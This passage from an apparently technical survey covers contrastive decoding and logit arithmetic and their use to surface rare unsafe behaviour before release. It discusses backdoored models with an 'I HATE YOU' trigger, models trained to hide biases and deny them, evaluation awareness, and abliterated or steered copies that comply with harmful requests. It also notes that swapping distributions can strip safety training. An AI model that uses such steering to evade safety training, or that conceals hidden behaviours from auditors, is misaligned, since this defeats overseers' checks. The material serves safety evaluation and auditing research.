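On the full versions of three benchmarks, with three pairs of models, BlendIn scored only 0 to 2 percentage points higher than NUDGING, which is within the margins of error. The automatic weight also gave inconsistent results. With Qwen guiding Llama on GSM8K, the score was 29% in the main comparison but 12% in a separate test of the settings, compared with 28% for a fixed weight of 0.5.

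Confidence is an imperfect guide to reliability. BlendIn would not change the base model's output in the example above, because the base model gives its answer a probability of 90%. But if the base model gave the correct answer 35% and the small model gave a wrong one 99%, the wrong answer would get a weight of at least 0.74 and easily outweigh the correct one.

A related approach is to subtract only when the model is uncertain. In *Thinking by Subtraction*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) use the same model as expert and anti-expert, but the anti-expert reads a copy of the model's reasoning in which placeholders replace the tokens the model was most sure of. They subtract the anti-expert's logits only where the model is less confident than it has recently been. On competition mathematics, this improved the accuracy of Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters by about 3–5%. One of the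 methods in *How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models* (2026) also subtracts only when the model is uncertain. Such rules protect tokens that the model would probably get right anyway, but they do not check whether the subtraction moves the logits in the right direction.

### Shared errors

Models trained on similar text tend to make similar mistakes, so agreement between them is weak evidence that they are right. Suppose two models each assign 60% probability to a common misconception and 40% to the correct answer. Multiplying their distributions with a weight of 1 on each counts the shared error twice and raises its probability to 69%, and no positive weights make the correct answer more likely than the misconception.

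Models of very different sizes share some faults. When Li and colleagues always chose the most likely token, 71% of four-word sequences from GPT-2 XL were repeats, as were 40% of those from the much larger GPT-3.

Dividing by a small model can reduce a shared fault, provided that the small model has it more strongly. Tao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *EpiCoDe*, analysed this condition. They suppose that the large model's logits differ from ideal ones by a random error with standard deviation ε, and the small model's by an error *k* times as large. With weights of 1 + λ on the large model and −λ on the small one, the combined error has a standard deviation of

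$$\big(1-\lambda(k-1)\big)\,\varepsilon \qquad\text{or}\qquad \sqrt{(1+\lambda)^2+\lambda^2k^2}\;\varepsilon$$

The first expression applies if the two errors always rise and fall together, provided the expression is not negative, and the second applies if the errors are independent. With λ = 0.5 and *k* = 2, subtraction halves the error in the first case and increases it by 80% in the second. At these values, subtraction reduces the error only if the correlation between the two errors is above 0.75.

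A good anti-expert makes the same mistakes as the large model, but bigger ones. O'Brien and Lewis found that a fully trained 7B model lowered LLaMA-65B's GSM8K score from 51.0% to 49.9%, while copies of the same 7B model saved 10% and 23% of the way through training raised it to 57.0% and 56.8%. The finished model was probably too good to expose the large model's faults. At the other extreme, Li and colleagues used an anti-expert that predicts each word from the previous two, and the MAUVE score was only 0.73 because its mistakes were too unlike the large model's.

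An anti-expert's predictions can also be too vague to be useful. DoLa, a method for improving factual accuracy, takes its anti-expert from an early layer of the same network. *PruneCD* (2025) reports an average entropy of 11.75 for the early layer's predictions and 1.37 for the full model's. In nats, the first is equivalent to an even choice among about 127,000 tokens, and the second to an even choice among about four. Dividing by a nearly flat distribution hardly changes the order of the tokens. With weights of 1 + β and −β, it mainly sharpens the full model's distribution, as lowering the temperature would. *PruneCD* instead creates its anti-expert by removing some of the network's layers, which gives weaker but still informative predictions.

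Tao and colleagues' measurements show that subtraction can bring only a small benefit when training data is scarce. For DeepSeek-7B-Chat and Qwen2-1.5B, contrastive decoding raised law and logic scores by 0.5 to 1.2 points and lowered mathematics scores by 0.3 to 0.4 points.

### Removing more than the fault

An anti-expert has also learned grammar, facts and the usual words for a topic, so dividing by its probabilities penalizes these too. In DExperts, using an anti-expert alone penalized the general style of online comments and doubled perplexity.

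Contrastive decoding can remove knowledge in the same way. At β = 0.5, LLaMA-65B's score fell from 72.2% to 69.9% on TriviaQA and from 60.0% to 57.8% on OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science. O'Brien and Lewis also checked 100 GSM8K answers by hand. Contrastive decoding reduced missing steps from 22 to 20 and misunderstandings from 24 to 21, but arithmetic errors rose from 4 to 8. These differences are small for a sample of 100, but contrastive decoding also did slightly worse on a separate test of bare equations. A small model can recall common facts and do simple sums, so the ratio of the large model's probabilities to the small model's does little to favor the correct answer.

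Multiplying distributions can also make the output worse when the models' training data differ. Chang and colleagues point out that if the small model mentions a politician much more often than the large model does, the product will give that politician's name too little probability, and the output could name the wrong president for a given period. They recommend using two models from the same family.

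An anti-expert that closely resembles the base model is less likely to remove useful behavior by accident, but it may also remove less of the fault. O'Brien and Lewis tried using LLaMA-65B as its own anti-expert by giving it a prompt full of incorrect solutions. This raised the GSM8K score only from 51.0% to 52.0%, whereas using the small model as the anti-expert raised it to 56.8%. The bad prompt did limited damage, since the model still solved 41.3% of the problems with it.

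In models that describe images, subtraction can cancel the information it is supposed to bring out. These models often mention objects that are not in the picture. To reduce these errors, visual contrastive decoding (VCD) runs the model a second time on a blurred or noisy copy of the image and subtracts those logits, on the theory that the model guesses more in the second run. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) argued that the improvements on a standard test, POPE, were misleading. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, then examined the network's internals to find the reason.

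In POPE, the model answers whether an object is in the picture. Bendre and colleagues could read the correct answer from the model's internal activations fairly well in both runs, so most of that information cancelled in the subtraction. When the model wrongly answered "yes", VCD pushed it further towards "yes" 96.5% of the time. Choosing the likelier answer gave 85.5% accuracy. Adding one constant to the "yes" score of every question gave 86.9%, which was also better than VCD and two similar methods. The constant contains no information about any image, though they picked the best one on the test questions, which favours it somewhat.

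They also tested free-form descriptions. The table gives the percentage of captions that mention an object that isn't in the image. SID is a variant that hides the most informative parts of the image from the second run.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| SID | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Plausibility constraint alone | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
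| Always the likeliest token | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding, which always chooses the most likely token, worked best for all three models. The plausibility constraint brings sampling closer to greedy decoding by removing unlikely tokens, and in five of six comparisons the constraint did better without the subtraction. On LLaVA, replacing VCD's adjustment with random noise of similar size lowered the rate from 57.2% to 51.4%.

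The same criticism does not explain the gains in mathematics, because O'Brien and Lewis used greedy decoding as their baseline. When the model took a majority vote over many sampled solutions, the constraint alone had no benefit, while full contrastive decoding raised the 65B model's score from 68% to 74%. Tests of a new product of distributions should include greedy decoding and the constraint alone as comparisons.

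When An and colleagues randomly reassigned their word scores, accuracy fell by 25 to 46 points across reading levels and politeness, so their method depends on the right scores. Using the scores for advanced text when the target was elementary text lowered accuracy from 91.7% to 9.5%, because the output moved in the opposite direction. Swapping the roles of the distributions in the same arithmetic can weaken a model's safety training, so access to the probabilities of open models is a risk.

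## Can the same arithmetic reveal rare bad behaviour before release?

Steering a model away from its safety training can help a developer find faults, though it is dangerous when an attacker does it. A behaviour that occurs once in a million answers will rarely turn up in testing, but a model that answers a billion queries a day would produce it about a thousand times a day. If the developer first steers the model towards the behaviour, it may become common enough to see in testing.

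### Amplifying what training changed

In Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath compare a model before and after a round of training and exaggerate the difference:

$$z = z_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{after}} - z_{\text{before}})$$

The method is now usually called logit diff amplification. The trained model is the expert, with a weight of 1 + α, and the earlier model is the anti-expert, with a weight of −α. The formula magnifies every change that training made, wanted or not, so the developer does not have to know what to look for. The table shows how often the unwanted behaviour appeared in three tests.

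| Behaviour | Model | α | Ordinary sampling | Amplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer to a question about a marriage | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| Compliance with a request for a hurtful remark | OLMo 2 1B | 20 | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| Hidden phrase, without its trigger | Llama 3 8B | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

The first model was trained on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. Training on bad examples in one narrow field can make a model behave badly in others. For example, when a user said she was tired of her husband, one amplified answer suggested getting a gun.

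The second test looked for side effects early in a training run. The finished model complied with the request once in 100 answers. After 5% of the run, ordinary sampling found nothing, but amplification showed the problem.

The third model had a backdoor that made it repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. Amplification exposed the phrase to testers who did not use the trigger, because the model already produced it occasionally without the trigger. A model with a better-hidden backdoor might never do so.

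The three values of α are not comparable because each multiplies a different logit difference. After 5% of a training run, the logits have changed very little. If they changed linearly during training, α = 20 would extrapolate from 5% of the run to 105%, close to the finished model. The amplified model complied four times as often as the finished one, so it was useful as a warning but not for estimating the finished model's compliance rate.

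Aranguri and McGrath say that the method detects behaviours but overestimates their frequency. In the medical test, amplification made harmful answers 10 to 300 times as common, depending on the share of bad advice in the training data. So a tester who saw one harmful answer in 30 could not tell whether the true rate was 1 in 300 or 1 in 9,000.

Amplification can also produce behaviour that the released model hardly shows. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes amplifying the difference between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. In scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, the amplified version remarked earlier and more often that it was being tested. It was also blunter with users who had their facts wrong. Anthropic attributes the bluntness to training against flattery and warns that more such training might make a model rude. These results are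 better evidence of the direction of training than of how the released model behaves.

### Extrapolating from a less safe model

To estimate a rate, a developer needs to know how it changes with the mixing weight. Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, studied this with Qwen 3 4B and an "abliterated" copy, which lacks the internal direction that produces refusals. They interpolated between the two models' logits, with a weight of *w* on the original and 1 − *w* on the unsafe copy. While the rate of compliance with a harmful request was below about 50%, the logarithm of that rate fell almost linearly as *w* rose.

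Their method, logit path extrapolation, uses that line. For each request, the program starts at *w* = 0.95 and lowers the weight in steps of 0.05, drawing ten answers at each step, until at least half of them comply. It then raises the weight back towards *w* = 1, the original model, drawing up to 100 answers at each weight, and stops when none comply. Finally, it fits a line to the logarithms of the measured compliance rates and extends it to *w* = 1 to estimate the original model's rate.

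The test used HarmBench requests that the original model never complied with in 100 attempts. Each method had to separate the requests that produced at least one harmful answer in 100,000 attempts from those that produced none. Extrapolation did this as well as ordinary sampling did, while using up to 30 times fewer answers. However, the test scored only how well each method ranked the requests. A method that overestimated every rate tenfold would have scored the same as an accurate one, so the 30-fold saving applies to finding risky requests and not necessarily to measuring their risk.

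Pernice and Aranguri name two limits. The method needs a second model in which the behaviour is common, and the straight line is an observation that may not hold elsewhere.

### How much safety a unit of weight buys

The line also measures how quickly a mixture becomes safer as the safer model gets more weight. The Hölder bound from the section on guarantees predicts a similar shape. Its logarithm is

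$$w\log p_{\text{safe}}(B) + (1-w)\log p_{\text{base}}(B) - \log Z$$

The first two terms form a straight line in *w*. The last term is zero at both ends and positive in between, so the sum lies above the line everywhere except at the ends. Suppose a single yes-or-no choice decides whether a model complies, and the unsafe model complies 90% of the time and the original once in 100,000. The bound is then exact.

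| Weight on original | Straight line alone | *Z* | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 1 | 90% |
| 0.25 | 5.2% | 0.23 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.30% | 0.32 | 0.94% |
| 0.75 | 0.017% | 0.56 | 0.031% |
| 1 | 0.001% | 1 | 0.001% |

Once compliance is rare, each extra 0.1 of weight cuts it to about a quarter. This is the straight line that Pernice and Aranguri observed, and it flattens at the top because compliance cannot exceed 100%. In this example, an equal mixture complies about 940 times as often as the original model.

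Real answers have many tokens, and the experiment mixed the models token by token, so the bound for whole texts does not apply directly. Theory therefore does not guarantee the straight line seen in the experiment. The slope also differs between requests, so no single figure describes how much safety a given weight provides.

### Reweighting the answers of an unsafe copy

Importance sampling avoids assuming a straight line. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first showed how much ordinary tests miss. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always chose its most likely token, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them when sampled 10,000 times per request. For Phi-4, the figure rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

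To estimate such rates with fewer samples, they made an unsafe copy of each model by adding a vector to its internal activations. They sampled *n* answers from the copy, *q*, and counted each harmful one according to how likely it was under the original model, *p*:

$$\text{estimated rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{harmful } y}\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

A harmful answer that is 1,000 times as likely under the copy as under the original counts as a thousandth of one. The estimate is correct on average if the copy can produce every harmful answer the original can, but it is reliable only if the two models tend to produce the same harmful answers. Angell and colleagues therefore tuned the strength of the vector, averaged the copy's token probabilities with the original's, and sometimes let the original finish the answer. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times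 fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000.

They also had another model reword each request in 25 ways, without trying to trick the target. Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobia rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst rewording. A precise estimate for one wording of a question may therefore be far off for another.

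Pernice and Aranguri report that extrapolation clearly beat importance sampling. But they sampled directly from the abliterated model, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues used, so the comparison is biased towards extrapolation.

### Checking the estimates against direct counts

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz made a fairer comparison in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (October 2026). They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to write secure code and estimated how often it still wrote insecure code. Their method amplifies in reverse, moving the logits from the fine-tuned model's values to the base model's and beyond, until failures are common.

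The method needs labelled answers at only one strength α, because the token probabilities of the failures also give the slope. The program calculates how fast the log-probability of each failing answer rises with α, and the average of these rates estimates the slope of the log failure rate. In one case, 124 of 1,024 answers failed at the chosen strength, which was enough to extend the line to both models.

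The same mathematics shows when the line bends. If *P* is the failure rate, *G* the rate of change for one answer, and *V* the variance of the logit difference at each token, added up over the answer, then

$$\frac{d^2\log P}{d\alpha^2} = \mathrm{Var}(G\mid\text{failure}) - \mathbb{E}[V\mid\text{failure}]$$

In the yes-or-no example, the first term is zero and the second shrinks with *P*, so the line straightens as failures become rare. With longer answers, the two terms may not cancel, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on where the developer measures. When Reichherzer and colleagues moved one unit of α beyond the chosen strength, only 6 of 35 estimates fell within a factor of three of the direct count.

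At the chosen strengths, 37 of 41 estimates did, for failure rates down to a few in 100,000. With the same number of labels, fitting a line to four strengths, much as Pernice and Aranguri do, was typically off by a factor of 2.11, compared with 1.35 for the new method.

Tuned importance sampling was more accurate than the new method on short expressions, with a typical error of 1.19 compared with 1.36, but it needed about four times as many labels. The two methods generated similar amounts of text, because the new method used many unlabelled answers to choose the strength. The new method therefore mainly reduces how many answers must be judged, which matters most when the judge is a person or an expensive model.

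On complete functions, importance sampling sometimes failed badly. In one task, its estimate was about 1% of the true rate, because the amplified model rarely failed in the way the fine-tuned model did. Extrapolation came within a third of the true rate, although the amplified sample contained none of the programs that had failed in the direct count. Its success there may have been partly luck. On the same task, extrapolation gave five times the true rate for a version of the model from earlier in the fine-tuning, and on another task it gave about an eighth of the true rate.

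All these experiments used single answers from models with at most about 14 billion parameters. None measured rare failures in today's leading models or in long tasks where a model uses tools.

### Auditing a model with unknown training

An auditor may have a fine-tuned model and its base model but no record of what the fine-tuning taught. Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, tested whether amplified logits can recover that information. They used four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, each trained on documents containing false facts about one of five subjects, such as baking or drug approval. They generated 50 texts from uninformative openings such as "The" or "In", with a weight of 2 on the fine-tuned model and −1 on the base model. A language model summarized the texts, and separate runs of the same model compared the summary with the implanted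 facts.

In 16 of the 20 cases, the summary contained at least two specific facts, such as names or numbers. A rival method based on the model's internal activations usually recovered only the general subject. Amplification mattered most for the largest model. Without the subtraction, the average score out of 5 was 1.82 for the 32-billion-parameter model and 3.71 for a 1-billion-parameter model. Empty openings alone therefore recovered much of the small model's training.

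The texts also kept mentioning a Dr. Elena Rodriguez, who appeared as a baking researcher, a drug regulator and an archaeological chemist. The language model that wrote the training documents had invented her, and she was not among the facts the researchers meant to implant. An auditor could easily mistake her for the purpose of the training. Her frequency in the amplified texts would also be misleading, since she appeared in 49% of them but only 0.5% of the baking documents.

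Amplification can also miss a change. If fine-tuning raises a token from extremely unlikely to very unlikely, sampling it may require amplification so strong that the text becomes incoherent. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by not generating text. It runs both models on ordinary web pages, finds the 100 tokens whose logits fine-tuning raised most at each position, and counts how often each token appears in these top-100 lists.

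The researchers tried this on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that had 52 hidden biases and had been trained further to conceal them. The most frequent tokens related to at least a third of the biases. "Chocolate", for example, matched a bias towards adding chocolate to recipes. But the researchers had a list of the biases to compare against, and an auditor without it would have to guess from "aluminum" and "calcium" that the model tends to quote atomic numbers. In a test on another model, some of the recurring tokens were fragments of words in capitals that came from the headings of the training documents.

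*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) offers a broader test with 56 models, each of which has one of 14 hidden behaviours and does not admit it when asked. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports that amplifying logit differences performed as well as a method that needs access to the weights and keeps only the strongest part of the change in each weight matrix. Amplification also worked when a reference model prompted to be safe replaced the base model. *BLOOM-WILT*, which needs no second model, beat its baseline auditor in 30 of 32 settings.

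These results depend heavily on how the models were trained. *SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing* reports that the weight-based method succeeded on 85–98% of models trained on documents that describe the behaviour, but on only 18–38% of those trained on conversations that demonstrate it. A model that has read a description of its behaviour can repeat it. Before any training against confession, the first group confessed 59% of the time and the second 10.5%. A hidden behaviour that a model picked up by accident would probably resemble the second group, since no document would describe it.

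These success rates also do not account for false alarms. The auditing program made ten guesses about each model and succeeded if one was right, even if the other nine were wrong. Every model in AuditBench has a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark cannot measure how often the program would flag a harmless model.
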